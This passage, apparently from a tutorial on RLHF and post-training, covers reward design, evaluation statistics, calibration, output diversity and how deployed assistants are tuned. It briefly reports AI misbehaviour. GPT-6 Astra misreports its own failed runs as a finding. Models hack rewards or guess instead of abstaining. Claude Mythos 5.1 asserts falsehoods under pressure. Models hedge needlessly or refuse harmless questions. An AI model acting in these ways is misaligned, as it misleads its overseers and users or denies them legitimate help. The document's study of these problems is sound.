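With either weighted sum, the model stopped solving problems and wrote only a guess with no working. The gated version gave a reward of 0.5 for a correct answer, 1 for a correct and brief one, and 0 for a wrong one. This made answers 44% shorter but lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. Normalizing the two rewards separately also failed, because it makes a minor quality count as much as correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reached the same conclusion with a search agent.

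If a gate's check accepts a wrong answer, style can still increase that answer's reward, and if it rejects a right one, the policy gets no reward for it. For the medical question, a sensible gate would require a safe dose before counting any other criterion. The thorough answer with the wrong dose would then score 0 even with the lenient grader.

### Whether the gains carry over

If training on checkable problems improved every kind of answer, developers could collect far fewer human judgments. Yin and colleagues tested this by varying the prompts and the reward while keeping the training method and the number of prompts per stage fixed. AIME is a set of hard competition problems. The AlpacaEval column gives length-corrected win rates on open-ended requests.

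| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half of each, with its own reward | 81.0 | 14.1 | 81.7 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics with answer check, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 84.8 | 48.8 |

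Training on mathematics also improved responses to open-ended requests, but by less than half as much as training on chat prompts did. More checkable data did not close the gap. Another team's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. By contrast, chat training with a reward model improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did, except on the hardest problems.

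These results come from small models that started without instruction tuning, so part of every gain may be due to the models learning to answer a request at all. The last row also had twice as much training as the others. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge, so its win rate doesn't measure whether the open-ended answers became more truthful, and a reward model that favors confident mistakes could also raise it. The evidence supports using both kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also supports this, citing work where a mix of answer checks and rubrics did better than either alone.

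Human preference remains the best guide where people want different things or where several answers are correct. Jain and colleagues point out that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want. People also have to decide which criteria belong in a rubric, how much each one matters, and whether the grader applies them properly. When labelers compare answers directly, a developer can first remove any that fail a reliable check. The labelers then choose between correct answers, so preferring the more pleasant one doesn't reduce accuracy.

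## Testing the trained model

A high reward shows that the policy learned what its training rewarded, which may differ from what users need. To judge whether the finished model is accurate across its inputs, a developer needs prompts that were not used in training and judgments that were not used as rewards.

### Comparing answers to new users' prompts

The most direct test uses prompts from people who contributed nothing to the training set. The new model and an older one answer each prompt, and judges who cannot see which model wrote which answer choose the better one. If the new model wins 550 of 1,000 comparisons, its win rate *w* is 55%. The 95% margin of error for *n* comparisons is about

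1.96 × √(*w*(1 − *w*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/1,000) ≈ 0.031

The true win rate is therefore probably between 52% and 58%. Judges almost certainly prefer the new model, but the preference could be slight or substantial. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many comparisons, and distinguishing a true win rate of 51% from an even split takes about 10,000.

The formula assumes that the comparisons are independent. They are not independent if 100 users supply ten prompts each, because one person's prompts tend to resemble each other. With a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same user, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as large, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to about 4.3 points. Collecting one prompt from each of 1,000 users gives more information for the same labeling cost.

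The source of the prompts can also favor one model. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results changed little, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

A win rate doesn't measure whether the winning answer was good enough to use, so judges should also mark each answer as acceptable or not. Partial credit doesn't measure this well either. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress. The two best models met 65% of the criteria on average, yet every piece of work would have needed revision or rejection. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported those failures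 as a key finding about the models it was testing. Answers can often fail even when each requirement is likely to be met. For example, an answer with a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent requirements meets all ten only 60% of the time.

### Public arenas and AI judges

Chatbot Arena and similar sites supply human comparisons that the developer does not have to pay for. Visitors vote between two unnamed models, and the site fits a rating to each model, on a scale where a lead of *d* points means

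P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% win rate and a 20-point lead to 53%, so users may barely be able to tell apart models that rank next to each other on the leaderboard.

Arena voters choose their own prompts and seldom check facts, which gives long, well-formatted answers an advantage. Analysts can estimate the advantage from length by adding the difference in length between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose a model wins 60% of its votes, which is a log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. The remaining 0.11 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. The correction can go too far, because some longer answers may have won by including something useful.

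Companies can also choose which results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* by Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and disclosed only the best score. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the highest of their ratings would be, on average, about two standard errors too high. A fair rating requires votes collected after the company has chosen its version.

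AI judges are much cheaper than human judges, but both favor long, polished answers. AI judges may also favor their own outputs, so a developer should avoid judging a policy with a model from the same family. A model from another company is safer, though it may have similar biases if it was trained on similar text and preferences.

Collecting more judgments reduces random error but not bias. With 100,000 AI comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.3 points, but if the AI judge favors one model by 5 points, the estimate is still off by 5.

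A smaller set of human comparisons can correct an AI judge's estimate of the win rate. Suppose the judge gives the new model a 60% win rate on 10,000 prompts. People also compare the responses to 400 of those prompts, where the new model wins 54% of the human comparisons and 61% of the judge's. Subtracting the 7-point difference from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 53%. Its precision depends on how often the judge and the people disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the margin of error is about 3.2 points, compared with 4.9 points from the 400 human comparisons alone. If they disagree on 25%, which is about as often as InstructGPT's labelers disagreed with each other, the margin is 4.9 points, so the AI judgments add almost no precision.

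### Results by category

The model with the highest overall score may not be the best one for a particular use. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167. A high score on the index also does not show that a model can do a particular job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on Epoch AI's own work tasks, and none met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of the index.

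The same thing can happen between two checkpoints of one model. In this invented example, judges compare each checkpoint with the SFT model on the same 1,000 prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Earlier checkpoint's wins | Later checkpoint's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and general questions | 600 | 306 (51%) | 348 (58%) |
| Code | 240 | 120 (50%) | 132 (55%) |
| Languages other than English | 110 | 55 (50%) | 55 (50%) |
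| Medicine | 50 | 29 (58%) | 15 (30%) |
| **All** | **1,000** | **510 (51%)** | **550 (55%)** |

The overall win rate rises by 4 points even though the medical win rate falls by 28. Medicine makes up only 5% of the prompts, so its fall lowers the overall rate by just 1.4 points. With 50 medical prompts, the later checkpoint's medical win rate has a margin of error of about 13 points. The 28-point fall is larger than that margin, but a fall from 58% to 50% would have looked like noise.

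Developers can measure performance in each important category by sampling it separately. With 400 prompts per category, each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The overall win rate is the average across categories, weighted by their share of real use. Testing many categories also produces false alarms. Among 20 categories in which nothing has changed, about one will appear to change at the 95% level, so developers should retest any surprising result on new prompts before acting on it.

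A human evaluation can leave out some of the hardest categories of input. OpenAI generally told its labelers to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, and some labelers used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they could not read. A translation can show whether the answer addressed the question but not whether a native speaker would find it natural. The developer should count the skipped prompts in each category and find qualified judges for them, because a win rate that excludes them measures performance on an easier set of inputs.

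Developers should report results separately for easy and hard prompts. InstructGPT, for example, did worse as instructions added constraints, as in a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. But developers should not define the hard prompts as those that the old model failed once. If the old model has a 50% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would get about half of those prompts right on a second try. An identical new model would therefore seem to have improved from 0% to about 50% on the hard prompts. To avoid this error, developers can use human ratings of difficulty, or choose the hard prompts from one set of the old model's attempts and score it on another.

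Categories missing from training need tests too. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case by fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. The same questions appeared under two labels, A and B. Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse.

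The team then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to questions labeled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. A test set drawn only from the training categories would have missed this drop. The model still had the knowledge, but training had made it answer as the character Alice. The same pattern appeared with larger models and when two real question sets replaced the labels. Ordinary models don't contain such clearly separated characters, so the experiment shows that this kind of failure is possible, not that it is common.

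### Failures too rare for an ordinary test

A model that gives acceptable answers 99% of the time gives 10,000 bad ones in a million. Some of those will be dull or badly formatted, but others may contain a wrong drug dose. An ordinary human evaluation includes too few serious errors to measure them. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to mark problems such as violent content and harmful advice, but several kinds were too rare in customer prompts for the team to find statistically significant differences between its models.

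Finding no failures does not prove that there are none. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 30,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 1 in 10,000, or 100 failures in a million conversations.

The bound also applies only to the mix of prompts in the test. In the earlier example, dose questions made up 0.1% of real use, or about 30 in 30,000 random prompts. Even if the model answers all 30 without a failure, its failure rate on dose questions could plausibly be as high as about 10%. Testing dose questions directly is far more efficient. Three thousand of them without a failure would lower the bound to 1 in 1,000. Since a million conversations contain about 1,000 dose questions, the upper bound would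 fall from about 100 dangerous answers per million conversations to about one.

Testers can also try to make the model fail by rewording a request, adding a false premise or hiding the important fact in a long document. The number of failures they find depends on their skill and effort, so it is not an estimate of how often users will encounter them. The developer can use these examples to fix the model and to look for the same problems in real use.

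### Why training on average reward leaves them in

RLHF maximizes the average reward over prompts and answers, which gives rare but serious failures little weight. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is dangerous and scores 10 points less than a safe one. Eliminating these answers raises the average reward by 0.001. Making every answer slightly more polished, for a gain of 0.01 points each, raises it ten times as much. The policy also has few chances to learn to avoid such failures. In a run like InstructGPT's, with about 256,000 sampled answers, a failure this rare would appear about 26 times, and the reward model might fail to penalize some of those.

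One response is to put a statistical limit on harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train two models on human comparisons, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness. The policy then maximizes the reward, subject to the condition

average cost + *K* × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

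Here τ is the highest average cost the developer will accept. The term with *K* makes the limit stricter during training, so the policy is more likely to pass the final test. In that test, the policy answers prompts kept out of training, and a standard statistical formula gives an upper bound on its true average cost. If the bound is above τ, the procedure returns no policy, and the developer can use an earlier model.

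For example, suppose the limit is 0 and the answers have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 test prompts, the 90% upper bound is −0.2 + 1.28 × 5/√4,000 ≈ −0.1, so the policy passes. With only 400 prompts, the bound is about 0.12, and the same policy fails for lack of evidence.

An earlier method without the final test broke the two strictest of five cost limits, while the new method met all five. The team ran each of these only once. In a separate set of 30 runs with a small Qwen model, the new method never returned an unsafe policy. By the calculation above, 30 runs without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 10%, the maximum claimed for the method.

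The guarantee covers average cost, so a model can meet it and still give a terrible answer. If 999 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 100, the average is about −0.9. The guarantee also relies on the cost model's judgments, and Chittepu and colleagues assume that the mix of prompts stays the same after release. They tested models with at most 3 billion parameters. A developer who cares about rare failures could give each unacceptable answer a cost of 1 and every other answer a cost of 0. The guarantee would then apply to the failure rate, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 would still take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

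Developers can address the failures directly with targeted training data. Ouyang and colleagues suggested having labelers look for a model's worst behavior, label it and add it to the training set. They expected this to greatly reduce both InstructGPT's acceptance of false premises and its needless hedging. The extra examples give the policy more than 26 chances to learn. People who didn't write those examples should write the test prompts, because the policy may have learned only the wording it saw. The developer should also retest related categories, since a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions about doses may start refusing harmless ones.

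### Skills the model has lost

Users can prefer the new model overall while it has become worse at something the old one did well. InstructGPT's losses, mentioned earlier, were on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests commonsense continuations, and on translation from French to English. To mix in pretraining text, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective:

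average reward − β × KL + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The last term rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text, and γ sets its weight. Adding this term improved the scores on every affected test without much effect on labelers' preferences. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still scored lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation.

A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for mixing pretraining text into the training. As the team raised the penalty's coefficient, β, the reward fell sharply, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Pretraining text requires a much wider range of skills than the customer prompts to which the penalty applies.

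To find small losses, the developer should give the model the same questions before and after training and count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose the old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the new one loses 70 of those but gains 40 others, for a net fall of 3 points. If the developer treats the two scores as separate samples, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the loss could be noise. Comparing the answers question by question reduces the margin to about 2 points, which is small enough to detect the loss.

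Some losses appear only when a user asks for something other than the default. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, studied everyday dilemmas in which opposing values lead to different but reasonable choices, such as whether to put one's own wishes or the group's first. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of these dilemmas. As expected, the models came to favor that side by default, including on topics left out of training. But they became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly told them to. This happened with SFT, DPO and RLHF, and with DPO and RLHF the effect grew as the KL penalty weakened.

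When the team described a value and asked which of two answers expressed it, the models that failed to follow the value usually failed this question too, so they were mostly not refusing the instruction. Further fine-tuning on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default. The decline came later in free-form writing, where some models could still argue for the opposing answer after they had stopped choosing it.

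The training data was deliberately one-sided, so these experiments do not measure the loss in any deployed assistant, but they show why a test should include instructions that go against the model's default behavior. An assistant that suggests recipes with meat by default is still accurate for a vegan user if it switches to vegan recipes when told to, and only a test with that instruction can show whether it does.

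### Calibration

Users need to know when to check an answer, so a model's confidence should match how often it is right. To measure this, the developer sorts answers into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers and 72 are right, the gap is 18 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group.

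OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that post-training can damage calibration. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training. One possible cause is that the ideal policy described earlier multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(*r*/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference model gives two answers 50% each and their scores differ by 2, then with β = 1 the policy gives them 88% and 12%. The scores may reflect tone as well as evidence, so the new probabilities need not match how often each answer is right.

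The model can also state its confidence in words, which is what most users see, but the usual way of grading discourages it from admitting uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 10% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Training and choosing models by such tests favors guessing.

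They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A guess that is right with probability *p* then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake costs 3 points, so a model that is 60% sure expects −0.6 from guessing and does better to abstain.

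Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 1, o4-mini averages −0.51 points per question and GPT-5-thinking-mini averages −0.04.

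Training can reward honest confidence in a similar way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* by Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) has the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and uses the reward

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Claiming 90% confidence earns 0.99 if the answer is "Canberra" and −0.81 if it is "Sydney". Naming Sydney with 30% confidence loses only 0.09. If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². The model does best by setting *q* equal to *p*, and it still gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right. The team reported better calibration with no loss of accuracy, whereas ordinary training for correctness made calibration worse. The method needs questions with known answers, so it offers little help with the confidence of an essay or a piece of advice.

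A calibration test should also count unnecessary doubt. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT, when told to say "I have no comment" if unsure, tended to give truthful but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods. This caution is unhelpful in the model that would not say what a cannonball does to a pumpkin. Reporting the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately reveals both confident falsehoods and unnecessary doubt.

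### Variety

Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made a model's summaries of the same post much more alike. Later studies found that models lose variety at several points in post-training, and some of the loss is easy to undo.

Part of the lack of variety comes from the chat format that models learn during instruction tuning, which uses special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, asked a model for random news 1,024 times. With a plain prompt, the stories covered sport, health, politics and other subjects, but with the full chat format nearly all were about science. Across five models and nine tasks, the plain prompt gave more varied output in 41 of 45 comparisons. One of the five models had been through SFT but not preference training, so preference training cannot be the sole cause.

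Changing the prompt restores some variety, so the model has not lost the ability to produce it. But removing the format can make the model worse at mathematics and at following precise instructions, because Yun and colleagues found that both depend on using the same format in training and in use. Developers should therefore measure variety in the format that users will get.

Reinforcement learning further reduces the variety of the output. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled ten summaries of each Reddit post and measured the share of word sequences that were distinct. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, that share fell from 0.37 after SFT to 0.17 after RLHF.

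The team then added a bonus for novelty. A small network predicts how the model's internal representation of the text will change with the next token, and the size of its error determines the bonus. Familiar choices become predictable and no longer receive a bonus, and the most likely token never receives one. The bonus raised the variety score to 0.24 at about the same reward. The gain was much smaller for a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, from 0.12 to 0.14. The reward model that measured quality was also used in training, so human comparisons would be better evidence that the summaries had not become worse.

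When a model is trained with verifiable rewards, the variety of its answers can keep falling after its accuracy has stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, the share of difficult test problems it solved in one attempt rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

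The explanation follows from the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, *p* is roughly 1/8, and success within 256 attempts is almost certain. More training on that problem cannot improve the 256-attempt score, but it concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favors. When the team updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the starting model's. Chen and colleagues turned this into a method that directs training towards problems that can still add to the score. Developers who filter out problems that look impossible to save computation may therefore want to bring some of them back.

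A model can give less varied answers and still produce as many useful ideas, because many of a more varied model's answers may be bad. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted only distinct answers that were also good enough. For open-ended programming tasks, a program had to run without errors, and two programs counted as different if they gave different outputs for the same inputs. By this measure, preference-tuned models produced more variety than SFT or base models, both in code and in creative writing.

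For example, suppose an SFT model and a tuned model each write 100 programs. If 30 of the SFT model's programs run and 80% of those are distinct, it has produced 24 useful programs. If 80 of the tuned model's programs run and only half of those are distinct, it has produced 40. Running without errors is a low standard, and a stricter one could change the result. To compare the models for a novelist who wants ten openings, the developer can sample ten from each, have a reader discard the bad ones and count the different ideas that remain.

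## How deployed assistants are tuned

Developers of deployed assistants repeat the steps above several times, and since 2022 they have added stages and changed who does the judging. Developers of open models publish much of this, while those of closed models reveal far less. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in The Batch newsletter, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The detailed recipes below therefore come from open models and older reports.

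### Repeated rounds of human feedback

Anthropic described an early assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022). Crowd workers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful of the two. About once a week, the team trained a new reward model and a new policy, then gave the policy to the workers for more comparisons.

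The team collected new comparisons using answers from each new policy because its reward models were least reliable among high-scoring answers, which were rare in the early data. Each new policy produced more of these answers, so the next comparisons covered the range where the reward model was weakest. To check that the improvement did not come only from having more data, the team trained two policies using about 44,000 comparisons each. Crowd workers preferred the policy whose comparisons included answers from newer models.

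Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat model in 2023. It started with 27,540 example answers and collected more than 1.4 million human comparisons in weekly batches, using answers from the latest model. For the earlier versions, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones, and it added PPO near the end.

One of the middle versions learned only from the newest samples and became worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier versions, which helped restore lost skills. A developer who repeats training should therefore keep old data for kinds of input that the latest round covers poorly.

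Llama 2's training also used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. An answer that scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety earned a reward of 0.1, so helpfulness could not make up for dangerous content.

### From human judges to AI judges

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a fully open example of tuning in several stages. According to Lambert, who led the project, the team first used supervised fine-tuning on about 1 million examples, many of them written by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. They then trained the model on about 1 million preference pairs, which made it much better at conversation. The last stage was a small reinforcement learning run on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which improved skills such as mathematics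 while preserving the model's other skills.

GPT-4o was the main judge of Tülu 3's preference pairs, rating answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and whether they followed the instructions, so the project's preference training used little new human judgment.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, gave verifiable rewards a much larger role. Its developers trained it in four stages:

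1. They fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 examples of reasoning, which they had sampled from an earlier reinforcement learning run and filtered heavily.
2. They ran reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers until the scores levelled off.
3. They sampled new answers from the result, kept the good ones and fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples. About three-quarters were reasoning problems and the rest were general requests.
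4. They ran reinforcement learning again, with verifiable rewards for reasoning and reward models for general requests.

DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. It used DeepSeek-V3 to judge each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety score covered both the reasoning and the answer.

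DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 of the last stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. For DeepSeek, preference training was a short final step after the model had learned to solve problems, whereas in InstructGPT it was the main source of improvement.

| Model | Example answers | Preference data | Main judges | Last stage |
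|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | 13,000 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Contractors | PPO with one reward model |
| Llama 2 (2023) | 27,540 | Over 1.4 million comparisons | Contractors | PPO with two reward models |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | About 1 million | About 1 million pairs | GPT-4o | Verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Over 100,000, then about 800,000 | 66,000 helpfulness pairs | DeepSeek-V3 | Verifiable and preference rewards |

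Since then, developers have spent much more computation on reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3.1, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, the full run took about 28 days on 224 processors, or roughly 150,000 processor-hours. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Lambert reports that scores were still rising when the team had to stop. He thinks training on human preferences is still part of the recipe but is changing more slowly than the rest and gets less of the industry's attention.

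### Training specialists and merging them

Training one model on everything forces a compromise between skills. For example, adding examples of precise instructions lowered Olmo 3's coding score. Several developers in 2026 avoid part of this conflict by training a separate specialist model for each area and then combining them. One way is to average their parameters, as Cohere did for Command A. A newer method is multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Lambert traces to the report on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash.

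All the specialists start from the same model after supervised fine-tuning. Each then gets more fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning in its own area, such as mathematics, coding or conversation. To merge them, the developer trains one more copy, the student. The student answers a prompt, and the specialist for that area calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The reward for each token is

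reward = ln(π_teacher(token | text so far) / π_student(token | text so far))

Suppose the student model has written "The capital of Australia is" and gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, while a specialist model for factual questions gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The reward is ln(0.05 / 0.7) = −2.64 for writing "Sydney" and ln(0.95 / 0.3) = 1.15 for writing "Canberra". The reward for each earlier word is about zero if both models gave it about the same probability. GRPO gave every word of the wrong answer the same negative advantage, so distillation locates the error much more precisely.

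The average reward at this point is 0.7 × (−2.64) + 0.3 × 1.15 = −1.50. This is the negative of the KL divergence from student to teacher, so maximizing the reward brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Because the student trains on answers it writes itself, it learns to recover from its own mistakes, which it could not learn by copying the specialists' finished answers.

Lambert reports nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten each for DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which goes through two rounds of distillation. Xiaomi did not give a number. These recipes need fewer successive versions of one model than Llama 2's did, but the developer has to build many specialists in parallel.

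Developers mostly use human preferences, rubrics and reward models while training the specialists. For MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi used programs and AI judges to check answers to problems with known solutions. For qualities such as helpfulness and safety, an AI judge compared each answer with a detailed rubric and a reference answer. During merging, the student learns these qualities mainly from the specialist's probabilities, although Xiaomi's method can also add a reward for the finished answer.

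The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agentic tasks, and then for general requests. The general stage combined fixed rules, reward models, and language models that acted as judges. Z.ai considers the reward models efficient but easier to exploit than the judges, and the judges less consistent. Z.ai also used answers written by people as examples of good style, because training only on model-written text tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose. The last step was distillation, with checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages had weakened.

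Distillation passes on the specialists' faults along with their skills. If the conversation specialist flatters users, the student earns reward for each flattering word. Prompts that span two areas are also difficult, since a question about the cost of a cancer drug might go to the finance specialist, which has had little training on medical cautions. A developer should therefore test the merged model on mixed prompts as well as on each specialist's own subject. Lambert adds that the leading laboratories are far from unanimous about using this kind of distillation.

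### What Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose

Anthropic still has people choose between answers, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. It hires workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Anthropic says post-training is meant to make the assistant's behavior match the values in Claude's constitution, a long document on how the model should think and act. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the training summary for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November.

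Google (2026) gives a similarly brief account of the Gemini 3 Pro family, which preceded Gemini 4. The Gemini 3 Pro post-training data included instruction examples, reinforcement learning data and "human-preference data". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* uses almost the same wording. In December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gave Google no credit for disclosing how it acquires data or whether it trains on user data.

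For GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including synthetic data and "human-generated text". The latter category could include labelers' example answers, but it is too broad to show how much human feedback the model received.

These descriptions show that Anthropic still uses human preferences in training and that Google used them to train its Gemini 3 models. They do not show how many comparisons people made, how many AI judges made, or which skills depended on them. The open recipes suggest that AI judges make most comparisons, but closed models may differ.

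### Written specifications as instructions for judges

A constitution can influence training only if something compares the model's answers with it. Anthropic described one way to do this for an earlier version, Claude 3. The model wrote messages relevant to a character trait, such as questions about values, and produced several responses to each. It then ranked the responses by how well they fitted the trait, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. People chose the traits and checked their effects but did not have to compare individual answers.

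OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a similar approach to safety training for the company's o-series reasoning models. A model first wrote answers with the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and a judge that was also given the rules selected the best ones. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these answers, including their reasoning, so that it learned to recall the rules unprompted. During reinforcement learning, the judge again scored answers against the written rules. OpenAI's broader Model Spec also covers matters such as political topics and tone.

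A written standard makes judgments more consistent, lets developers change a rule without collecting thousands of new comparisons, and lets outsiders see what the company intended. Anthropic calls its constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all other guidance and training consistent with it. But a document cannot settle every case, and a judge may misread it or apply one rule too widely.

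Training can also fall short of the standard, and Anthropic says that Claude's behavior may not always reflect the constitution. The company found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. When a system prompt told the model to assert something false, it complied more often if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. Developers therefore need to test behavior directly, even when the written rules are clear.

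### Learning from live use

Users of deployed assistants give more feedback than any labeling team could. Some click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, while others edit a draft, ask the same question again, or accept a suggested line of code. Companies usually compare this feedback across versions in A/B tests to choose which one to release, but they can also turn it into rewards for training.

Cursor, a code editor, used online reinforcement learning to tune Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) describes the method. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion received clear feedback because the programmer either accepted it or did not.

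Too many poor suggestions interrupt a programmer's work, so the model also had to learn when to suggest nothing. In Cursor's illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability *p* of being accepted, its expected reward is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor needed data from the current policy, so it released new checkpoints to users throughout the day. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting enough responses for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

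The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) while being interrupted less often.

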